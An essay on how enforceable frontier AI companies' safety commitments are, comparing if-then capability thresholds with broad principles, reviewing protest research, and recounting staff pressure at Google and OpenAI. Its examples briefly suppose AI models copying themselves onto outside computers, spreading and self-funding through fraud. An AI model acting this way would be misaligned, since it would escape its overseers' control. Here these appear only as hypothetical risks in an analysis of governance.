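# Named Thresholds or General Principles: Which AI Safety Commitments Can Be Enforced?

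## What the two kinds of commitment are, and what makes one enforceable

Companies that build the most capable AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish policies on the severe risks those models might pose. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though each company has its own name for its document. A typical framework describes the dangers the company will test for, the protections it will add if it finds them, and who decides whether to release a model. The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

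METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own.

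The first companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but enforcing them need not involve a court. Protesters, journalists, customers, investors and regulators can put pressure on a company from outside, and its own staff and board can do so from inside. They all need grounds for saying the company has broken its promise, and the strength of those grounds depends a good deal on how the company worded it.

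### A scale from broad posture to decision point

A decision-point commitment names a trigger (a threshold, an event or a date) and the action that must follow it. A broad posture states an aim or a principle and names no trigger, required action or date. These are the two ends of a scale, and most real promises fall somewhere between them. Take an invented company that worries that a model might copy itself onto outside computers and go on running there. It could write its promise in any of these ways:

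| Wording | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| "We will take every care that our models stay under human control." | Nothing. Almost any conduct fits. |
| "We will hold a model back from release where appropriate." | Whether the company has ever held one back. No release can count as a breach. |
| "If a model can copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there, we will not release it until safeguards prevent this." | Whether the model came out. Only the company knows what its own tests showed beforehand. |
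| "Before each release, a named outside laboratory will set the model twenty published copying tasks and publish the score within seven days. If the model completes five or more, we will not release it until the laboratory confirms in writing that our safeguards hold." | Whether the testing took place, the score, the date, and whether the release waited for the confirmation. |

The "where appropriate" wording deserves the most suspicion because it sounds firm, naming a drastic action, but no event obliges the company to take it. The promise that begins with "if" is much better, though whoever runs the tests still decides whether the trigger has occurred, and people can argue about what counts as preventing something. Outsiders can run their own tests on a public model, but only after it has been released. Bringing in the laboratory closes most of these gaps, but it also replaces the harm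 the company fears with a score on twenty tasks, which a company can game.

Real frameworks tend to specify when a company will act more clearly than what it will do. METR found capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company says it will act, in nine of the twelve. Nine also had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. But the promised actions can be vague. For example, Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

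Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for grave steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The criteria are strict for a young field, and the scores cover only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores. Five of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have since published fuller frameworks.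 In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers judged that these newer frameworks still have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### If-then commitments

Most decision points in these frameworks take the form "if a model can do X, the company will do Y." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats such if-then commitments as the basis of many of the actions in the frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using chemical and biological weapons as the worked example.

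The fear in that example is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to, but a capable enough model would give the knowledge to anyone who wants to make one. So Karnofsky begins with a "tripwire" that is triggered when a model can coach a malicious person to the point of having a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the rough numbers given in the paper's notes, the chance might be anything above 10%, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

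Once a model has that ability, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The company may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A company that cannot meet these conditions should "not deploy or even store" such a model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

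It is hard to tell when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal test would give the task to one group of novices with the model and another without it, and count how many in each succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve releasing weapons. Testers can have people do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so they more often ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when the tests indicate that the ability is near. Anyone trying to enforce the promise must nearly always rely on test results as a substitute for observing the ability itself. Karnofsky also leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, even in an example built for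 clarity.

Conditional promises have a political appeal that has little to do with enforcement. People who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who think them decades away can sign the same text, because if the sceptics are right, the condition never comes true. Painter (2025), writing as METR's policy director, made this case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, and reported from advising companies that leaders hired more security and safety staff once they could see that missing safeguards might one day delay a model. If that is right, an if-then commitment can do some good inside a company even when nobody outside is checking. The evidence is the impression of one adviser, whose organisation helped to invent the policies.

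The form does not suit every danger. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, and concedes that the worst risks may be ones nobody has listed. He also says that, over the long run, one should not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

### Rules, standards and the case for breadth

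Lawyers have long debated the same choice, between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires when applying it to something a person has already done. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. Because people can more easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it.

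On this account, a company that publishes a capability threshold has to work out early what it fears and how to test for it. If it publishes a broad posture instead, it puts off that work, and much of it falls to the journalist or regulator who later tries to show that the company fell short.

There is still a serious case for broad commitments, starting with the difficulty of predicting which risks will matter most. Early frameworks mentioned models that spread across the internet and funded themselves through fraud. Painter, who had promoted such frameworks, soon came to worry more about models that automate AI research, which the initial policies had left out. A company bound tightly to the early list would have been preparing for what Painter considered the lesser danger. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, saying they allow flexibility while the science of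 risk assessment is young.

Precision also makes it easier to comply with the letter of a commitment but not its purpose. The invented company that promised to act at five tasks out of twenty has no duty to act at four, however alarming those four are. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A 55 limit would not slow them, but "Drive slowly" might bring them down to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean slower than usual. Precise drafting can also create exceptions and loopholes that a general duty would not have.

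A vague promise may also be the only one on offer. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer commitments, which have advantages of their own. Soft commitments can also harden. In 1985 governments agreed a convention on the ozone layer that was binding but mostly urged action rather than requiring it. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with detailed rules. If campaigners had insisted on a precise text in 1985, they might have got nothing.

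How far these arguments apply to AI companies depends on who interprets the promise. American antitrust law rests on a phrase as loose as "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and it works because courts have spent more than a century interpreting that phrase. Abbott and colleagues describe legal commitments along three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is how legally binding a commitment is, precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority outsiders, such as courts, have to interpret and apply it. When delegation is high, a court decides what a vague text means, but when it is low, that decision usually falls to the party that made the promise, which can read the text in its own favor.

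Abbott and colleagues were writing about states, and companies are subject to more law than states are. But most frontier safety frameworks involve little delegation, since the company writes the text, runs the tests and announces the result. Precise wording then has to settle questions that a court would otherwise settle. The drivers who slow to 40 are reading "slowly" in good faith, and a conscientious AI company might likewise do more under a general principle than under a threshold, but outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from a company that was doing nothing.

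### Four tests of enforceability

A promise is enforceable to the extent that others can see a breach, attribute it to the company and impose consequences for it, and that the company cannot easily rewrite the promise first. Precision mainly helps others see a breach. Delegation determines who has the authority to decide that one occurred, and obligation affects how severe the consequences are.

**Can others see a breach?** The least precise commitments on Abbott and colleagues' scale are so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies with them. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in the AI frameworks, where vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Even when the wording is clear, someone has to read the commitments and check whether companies follow them. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024,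 an industry observer complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. In 2025, Painter similarly worried that companies would publish long evaluations and no technically able outsider would go through them.

To enforce a commitment, someone has to be able to attribute a breach to a particular company, and preferably to a particular person's decision. Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if they all lower their standards together, each can point to the others. Many frameworks also leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. Cohere's is an exception. Although it had the lowest overall score, it gives the chief scientist final authority over whether a product is ready.

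**Does a breach have consequences for the company?** It might be fined, lose customers or staff, or be embarrassed. These consequences have to outweigh what the company gains from the breach, and that gain can be large, since a rival that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies another weakness in the voluntary commitments, which is that no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal safety governance fails or key people leave. California has begun to change this with fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

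**Can the company change the commitment before anyone enforces it?** All twelve frameworks allow for revision, but their safeguards vary. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to get board approval for changes, publish them before they took effect and keep a log of differences. METR lists nine versions of that policy since September 2023. Microsoft committed to publishing updates "where appropriate". Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold with its board's approval.

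An escape clause can have the same effect without any redrafting. Karnofsky suggested that early promises might lapse if a company that ignores such limits came close to building more capable models. As Painter described METR's original proposal, a company using the clause would also have to alert the authorities and call for the state to step in. Arms control treaties have a similar clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Both clauses are weak because the party that wants to leave judges whether it may.

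Revision can be honest, and a framework frozen in 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But Stelling and colleagues think outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves a framework or weakens it without a change log and reasons. California now requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That exposes a rewrite without preventing it, and the explanation may come after the change. The rule also affects precise promises more than vague ones. If a company raises a numerical threshold, critics can quote the old number, but a company that promised "appropriate" care can lower its standard without changing the text.

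## What research on protest demands has found

Companies often make promises because somebody has pushed them to. The people pushing can ask for a definite action, which might get them a decision-point commitment, or for a general improvement, which will more likely get them a broad posture. The usual advice is to be definite. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named a "lack of clear political objectives" and infighting as the two most important internal threats to a movement's success.

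The research supports this advice less firmly than one might expect. Scholars have studied demands that they call "concrete", "minimalist", "cohesive" or "actionable", and these labels mix at least four properties. A demand is cheap if granting it would cost the target little. It is specific if it names the action the target should take, single-issue if it concerns one problem, and dated if it sets a deadline. A demand can have any of these properties without the others, as some invented demands on an AI company show:

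| Demand | Cheap | Specific | Single-issue | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take safety seriously." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Publish your safety test results by 1 March." | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Stop training new models by 1 March." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Publish your test results, and list the books you trained on." | Fairly | Yes | No | No |
| "Protect jobs, artists, children and the climate." | No | No | No | No |

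A company can satisfy the demand to "take safety seriously", or appear to, by issuing a statement. A demand to stop training is as specific as a demand for test results, but granting it could put the company out of business. Some campaigners want AI companies to stop, or at least to pause, so it matters to them why past protesters won. If definite demands succeeded mainly because they were easy to grant, wording a hard-to-grant demand more carefully will not help much.

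### What the demand costs the target

The most detailed evidence on cost comes from Nepal. In *The Power of Words*, Vüllers and Schwarz (2019) studied protests that organisations had announced but not yet held, since a threatened strike or blockade gives the government a few days to avert it with a concession. They searched two national newspapers for the years 2007 to 2010, just after the civil war, and found 526 announcements, or 814 cases when each district covered was counted separately. In 51 of these cases (6%), the government made a concession that led the organisers to call off the protest.

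Vüllers and Schwarz sorted the demands into two groups of roughly equal size. "Maximalist" demands called for fundamental change, such as a federal system based on ethnicity. "Minimalist" demands included things the government could grant quickly, such as compensation payments or the release of detained party members. Other things being equal, a minimalist demand was about six percentage points more likely to win a concession. That is a big difference given that most announcements won nothing, but the estimate is not very secure. It comes from a model that leaves out last-minute announcements, where the result is statistically significant at the loose 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The result is significant at the 5% level when those announcements are included. There were also only 51 successes to analyse, and one government decision could count several times if the protest covered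 several districts.

The threat behind the demand seems to have mattered more. A tactic that would shut down a large part of the country raised the chance of a concession by about ten percentage points, and union backing for the announcement raised it by about eight.

This study shows at most that protesters do better when their demands would require a government to give up less. It groups demands by how much the government would have to give up, not by how specific they are. The minimalist group includes general accusations and complaints that named no action. Vüllers and Schwarz put them there on purpose, reasoning that a government can answer a vague complaint with an equally vague concession and so give up little. The group therefore holds some of the most specific demands in the data alongside the least specific. A maximalist demand could also be quite specific, since "introduce a federal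 system" names an action. Unions mostly made specific policy demands and did well, but they also had members, money and long practice at striking, so nobody can tell from these data how much the specificity helped.

Cost also mattered in a study of many more countries. *Dynamics of political protests* (Klein and Regan, 2018) distinguished concession costs, the political harm to a government from giving way, from disruption costs, the harm to it while the protest goes on. Klein and Regan scored 10,133 protests in 161 countries between 1990 and 2014. A pay claim by government workers, for example, would score low on concession costs, while a call for the national leader to resign would score high. In their summary of the study, they report that governments accommodated 11% of protests with low concession costs and 2.5% of those with high ones. Disruption made a larger difference. Governments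 accommodated 17% of highly disruptive protests, which were bigger, longer or held in more important places, and 3% of the least disruptive.

However, Klein and Regan also raised the concession score if protesters used violence or had made the same demand before, so some of the gap between 2.5% and 11% may be unrelated to what protesters asked for. A low concession score was also far from enough to ensure a response. When the protest also caused little disruption, governments disregarded it 75% of the time.

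### Whether the demand names an action

*World Protests* (Ortiz, Burke and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence in favour of concrete demands. It analysed 2,809 protests in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020 and found that 42% had some demonstrable achievement, usually a partial one. The researchers judged that concrete demands had a better chance of success than structural ones. Their examples of concrete demands are raising wages, restoring a food or fuel subsidy, and halting a construction project. The structural issues include inequality, free trade and imperialism.

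These two sets of demands differ in cost and in who can grant them, as well as in how specific they are. A pay rise costs far less than an end to inequality, and a nearby employer can grant it. Ortiz and colleagues found that protests achieved less against distant opponents, such as the G20 or the International Monetary Fund, than against governments and employers. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether the wage protesters won because they demanded a specific action, because the action was affordable, or because someone nearby could take it.

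Testing the effect of a demand requires changing the demand while holding the rest of the protest constant. Leuschner (2024) came close to this in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*. She asked 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels to imagine a protest in their own municipality about the shortage of affordable housing. Some read that the protesters wanted them to "convert a vacant office space into affordable housing", and others read that the demand was to "resolve the housing crisis". Leuschner also varied whether 10 or 500 people took part, and whether they all chanted peacefully or some squatted in an abandoned house. The politicians then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to listen to the protesters, meet them, or raise the matter within their party.

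Naming an action made no detectable difference, whereas peaceful conduct raised a combined score for the three reactions by a quarter of a point. Leuschner used a sample large enough to detect small effects, so a large benefit from the specific demand looks unlikely, at least in this setting. If anything, politicians who read the specific demand were slightly less inclined to listen.

Leuschner offers two possible explanations. Belgium's housing problem is well known, so politicians who read the abstract demand may have thought of a policy themselves, which would have made the two versions more alike than she intended. Or politicians may have felt that protesters with such a clear demand had nothing further to explain.

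The result is stronger evidence against the usual advice than it first appears, because converting one office is both more specific and much cheaper than resolving a housing crisis. The protesters in the story who asked for the conversion still got no more attention. However, Leuschner measured only attention, and did not ask the politicians whether they would convert the office. A definite demand might not help protesters get a meeting but still help them during it.

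### One issue or several, and by what date

The evidence for sticking to one issue is better. Much of this research goes back to William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Vüllers and Schwarz report that Gamson found single-issue groups more likely to succeed with governments than groups with several issues, and argued that trying to influence an opponent works better than trying to displace it. But a group with one issue may want less than a group with five, so here too the difference could partly reflect how much the government has to concede.

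In *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, Mueller (2022) used language-processing software to measure how similar protesters' stated motives were at 97 protests in Europe and Latin America. The more cohesive crowds were more likely to win concessions within three years, after controlling for other variables. Mueller then ran an experiment in which people saw pictures of an imaginary protest in South Africa, with either matching or differing messages on the signs. People who saw matching messages were more likely to say they would vote for a tax increase to meet the protesters' demands, such as access to education. This suggests that unity can help even when a demand is expensive.

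Protesters can unite behind a vague demand. If every sign in a crowd reads "Justice now," the message is cohesive but not specific. Leuschner points out that the messages in Mueller's experiment were mostly abstract.

Mueller's experiment tested ordinary survey respondents, but unity also seems to sway politicians. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, made-up television reports about a march by asylum seekers. In every report the marchers wanted a shorter, clearer and more humane asylum procedure. In some reports that was the whole crowd's only demand, while in others part of the crowd was calling for peace in Syria. Politicians who saw the united march scored about 0.3 points higher on 0-to-10 scales of how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and how willing they were to act. Since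 practically no Belgian politician objects to peace in Syria, Wouters and Walgrave conclude that the second demand hurt the marchers by making their message less clear.

A third of a point is a small effect, about the same as drawing 5,000 people instead of 500. The politicians' existing opinions and party mattered far more than either, so a campaigner gains much more by finding a sympathetic politician than by improving the placards. The model's score for willingness to act is about 9.5 for a politician with every characteristic that favoured the marchers and 2.2 for one with none of them.

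Similarly, Fassiotto and Soule (2017), in *Loud and Clear*, found that American women's protests between 1961 and 1995 were more likely to influence Congress when their messages were focused and clear. *The Effects of Multi-Grievance Mass Protests on Individual Attitudes* reports that Colombia's 2019 mass protests, which had a range of causes, increased support for human rights, an issue the media covered heavily. The protests did not change attitudes to income distribution or clientelism (trading favours for votes), although the protesters had raised both.

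Mueller's *Most protests fail. What are activists doing right when they win?*, written for a general audience, compares two American marches. The 2017 Women's March combined reproductive rights with welfare, the environment and racial justice, and won few concrete concessions. The March for Life had a single message about banning abortion, and Mueller credits it with contributing to the reversal of *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. The comparison overstates the advantage of a single message, since abortion's opponents had also marched every year since 1974 and won over one of the two main parties. Still, a march on an AI company's offices could easily attract people worried about jobs, copyright, electricity bills and human extinction, and these studies suggest that it would do better to pick one issue. As a compromise, Mueller suggests that broad movements give each protest a different theme.

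None of these studies compared demands that set a date with demands that did not. Every announcement in Nepal gave the government a deadline of sorts, since it had to act before the day of the protest to stop it. Because all the cases had one, the data cannot show what difference it made. The argument for dated demands has to rest on what happens after the target agrees, when a date makes it easier for outsiders to see that a promise is overdue.

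### How much protest achieves at all

The wording of a demand can have little effect if protests rarely change anything, and some evidence suggests that they rarely do. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of nearly all protests in the United States from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the environment. They tracked online interest, opinion surveys, election results and politicians' behaviour before and after each wave began, and compared places with more protest to places with less. The protests prompted a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on public opinion, election results and politicians' behaviour.

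The exception was the Black Lives Matter wave after the death of George Floyd in 2020, which increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that protests that break rules accomplish more than orderly ones. The wave is also hard to reconcile with the advice to keep to one issue, because some of the movement's spokespeople, as Mueller notes, thought it wrong to seek justice for Black Americans without also pursuing it for women, trans people and others. This is only one case, and the protests had a very clear subject even if the movement's programme was broad. But if a tidy list of demands were the main reason protests succeed, it would be hard to explain why this was the only one of the 14 waves that influenced politicians.

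*Do protests work?*, a review limited to the highest-quality studies, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It reports 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts, but finds it unclear how far the results generalise. This is compatible with Gethin and Pons's findings, since protests can have a real effect in a few places and none in most. Comparing the periods before and after a single wave of protest could also miss slow effects. Ortiz and colleagues say that success rarely follows from one event and usually takes many years of protest about the same grievance.

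Campaigners cannot use the headline success rates to estimate the odds of winning a particular demand, because the rates measure different things. Ortiz and colleagues' 42% includes partial achievements, and some of the employers and governments involved might have raised wages or restored subsidies anyway. The 6% in Nepal covers only concessions made in the short period between the announcement and the planned protest. Mueller reports the share of mass protests that met their stated objectives, which fell from two in three in the early 2000s to one in six by the early 2020s. Comparisons within a single study are more useful to campaigners than any of these figures.

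### The case against making demands

Some movements deliberately avoid definite demands, because a precise demand lets the target work out the least it must do to end the protest. Vüllers and Schwarz mention an invitation to mediation talks and a commission of inquiry as concessions that require very little of a government. A company that faces a demand to publish a safety policy can publish a weak one and declare the matter closed. Protesters who ask for something larger and less defined are harder to placate with small concessions. The dip in listening that Leuschner saw, if it is real, would fit this worry about precise demands, because a politician who already knows exactly what protesters want has less reason to talk to them.

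Campaigners also have difficulty knowing what to ask for. The companies' own early frameworks left out the automation of AI research, and campaigners, who know less about the models, could easily have made the same mistake. They might then have won every demand and still left the public unprotected from that risk.

Some activists object on principle to narrowing a movement's demands. They believe that causes belong together, and that dropping some to please officials betrays the people who care about them. Broad demands can also help a movement grow, and size impressed the Belgian politicians about as much as unity did. But a movement with a single message can still have a broad membership. Mueller finds that a coalition of different kinds of people makes a cause look like more than a radical fringe. Occupy London lacked a single message and called for income redistribution, clean energy,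 health services and much else. Some members of Parliament said they could not work out what the protesters wanted, and Mueller reports that no major response followed.

The advice to ask for little has weaker support than the advice to be clear. Movements have repeatedly won large concessions. Campaigners against slavery eventually prevailed, even though it was one of the most profitable institutions in the world. Vüllers and Schwarz, whose data favour minimalist demands, acknowledge that nonviolent campaigns have brought down governments and that mass participation is one of the best predictors of their success. According to Mueller, nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones.

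Many of these ambitious goals were simple to state. "The president must resign" names an action and concerns one issue, even though it asks the president to give up all power. The history of successful maximal movements therefore shows that enough pressure can sometimes win very large concessions, not that vague demands work. People also remember the movements that won, and asking for everything can be dangerous. Klein and Regan recount that during the Iranian protests of 2017–18, the authorities moved from arrests to beatings, and then to shootings once protesters were demanding that the country's leaders resign.

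### From governments to AI companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns governments. Almost 80% of the protests that Ortiz and colleagues analysed made demands of governments, and only 23% opposed corporations or employers (a protest could have more than one target). Klein and Regan's study and the studies of Nepal, Belgium and the American Congress cover only governments or politicians.

Much of the reasoning in these studies depends on elections. Leuschner expected politicians to respond to protesters they believed were their own voters, and Vüllers and Schwarz think the Nepalese government gave way to large shutdowns because the public would blame it for the disruption. An AI company answers to investors and customers rather than voters, depends on staff it cannot easily replace, and has to worry about what regulators might do. A crowd of 5,000 outside its offices may include nobody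 whose opinion affects its income.

The part about costs probably carries over best to companies, since a company can also compare what it would lose by giving way with what it would lose by holding out. Vüllers and Schwarz cite economic research showing that even the threat of a strike can lower a company's share price. Employees are well placed to make that kind of threat, as Google's staff showed when they objected to a military drone contract in 2018. Ortiz and colleagues found that protesters had more success against targets such as employers and local corporations than against the financial sector and other distant opponents. A large AI company resembles a local employer for its own engineers, but nearly everyone else deals with it as a distant institution.

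An AI company that pauses a model may also lose customers to a competitor that carries on, a risk that a government ministry does not face when it raises teachers' pay. This may well make some of the most specific safety demands among the most expensive to meet. Nothing in the protest research suggests that campaigners can avoid this problem by wording a demand well. They would have to make refusing more damaging to the company, or agreeing less damaging, perhaps by getting several companies to accept the same limit at once.

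The other difficulty is that most of these studies measure concessions (what a target grants or promises under pressure) but not compliance (whether the target then does what it promised). Vüllers and Schwarz acknowledge that they could not check whether the Nepalese government kept its promises once a protest was called off. For example, the government could not legislate a pay rise in the few days before a strike, so it promised one, and they counted the promise as a concession. In most of the seven cases in which ethnic organisations won something, the government had promised only to discuss their demands.

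The experiments measured an even earlier stage of politicians' responses. Wouters and Walgrave asked politicians what they would consider doing, and Leuschner asked how likely they were to listen or hold a meeting. Gethin and Pons come closer to real outcomes because they looked at policies legislators adopted as well as those they proposed, but they measured whether protest changed policy, not whether anyone kept a promise made to protesters.

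Protesters may not get what they wanted even when the target keeps its promise. Mueller's example of a clear and united demand is Take Back Parliament, a British campaign for proportional representation, which she credits with a landmark referendum. The government held the referendum in 2011, which a researcher counting concessions would record as a success. But the alternative on the ballot was a different system that is not proportional, and voters rejected it.

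This gap matters more for AI safety commitments than for most of the demands in these studies. If a union wins a pay rise, its members will notice if the money does not arrive, but few people outside an AI company can tell whether it has taken "appropriate" care with a new model. Suppose one group of campaigners asks the company to take safety seriously, and another asks it to publish certain test results by 1 March. The first group may well get its answer sooner, since agreeing commits the company to very little, and a study like the one in Nepal would count this as a win for a minimalist demand. The second group may have to wait longer or push harder, but if it wins, anyone can check on 2 March whether the company has published the results.

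## Staff pressure at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees can put pressure on a company in ways that outside protesters cannot. They sometimes know whether the company is keeping a promise. The company also needs their work, especially in AI, where a few researchers are very hard to replace. But it pays them, decides what they may tell outsiders, and can dismiss them.

It is hard to say how often staff campaigns succeed. Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer archive, has catalogued hundreds of protests by technology workers, but a list of protests does not show which ones changed what a company did. The best-known cases are not a fair sample, because petitions that managers quietly ignore rarely make the news. These cases are mainly useful for comparing a narrow aim with a broad one that staff had at the same company.

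### Google's drone contract and its weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google won a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from military drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, until journalists revealed it in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize, and enforce" a clear policy against building technology for warfare (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

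On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company's Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it kept working on the footage for nine more months and then let the contract lapse.

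The demand for a policy led to Google's AI Principles, which Pichai published six days after Greene's announcement. They included a list of "Applications we will not pursue", with weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" among them. The list made the principles more specific than a broad statement of values, because it named things Google would refuse to build. However, the pledge covered only weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and it is debatable whether software that helps analysts read drone footage fits that description. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, Castelino (2018) thought it unclear whether the principles could be used to hold the company to account.

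Staff pressure is not the only possible reason Google gave up Maven. Executives described the contract as worth $9 million, although The Intercept found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Greene's division was also pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, so calming the staff by dropping Maven may have seemed worth the lost revenue. That explanation fits less well with Google's withdrawal from the JEDI competition later that year, when it cited its new principles and gaps in its government certifications. Press exposure surely mattered too, because Google had hidden the work. Only about a dozen employees resigned, but AI specialists were scarce and the petition suggested that more might leave. Nobody can separate these influences using one case, and they probably strengthened one another.

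The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted all four items on its list of applications it would not pursue. To explain the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that AI had become much more widespread and that companies in democracies needed to support national security (Tiku and De Vynck, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence to keep its technology in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins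 Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

Google had to let the Maven contract lapse only once, on a set date, and then had nothing left to revise. But it had to keep its weapons pledge every year, as governments and markets changed, and it could delete the pledge without anyone's consent.

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said they had always meant weighing benefits against harms and required the benefits to be substantially greater. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned from the company that year, objects that nobody can violate a principle of deciding each case when it comes up. Turner also quotes Hassabis's best argument for flexibility, that anyone who draws bright lines years in advance will probably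 draw them in the wrong places.

Some evidence supports Hassabis. In February 2026, a year after deleting the pledge, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, in a report that Turner quotes, found records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So a company with no published ban can still turn down weapons work. But if the review had supported staying in the contest, outsiders would have had no promise to cite in objecting.

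The pledge did not guarantee good conduct even while it was in force. A former employee filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors, alleging that Google broke the pledge in July 2024. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), someone with an Israeli military email address asked for help getting Google's Gemini model to recognise drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and support staff made suggestions and ran tests. Google replied that it had answered a routine question from an account spending less than a couple of hundred dollars a month, too little for any "meaningful" use. The principles set no minimum for spending or use, so the two sides could disagree about whether a breach had occurred even if they agreed on the facts.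 Still, the complaint was possible only because Google had published a specific promise and repeated it in its filings.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and its computing pledge

OpenAI required staff who resigned to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth more than all their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promptly said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause. Within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

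OpenAI had made a much bigger promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after making the promise.

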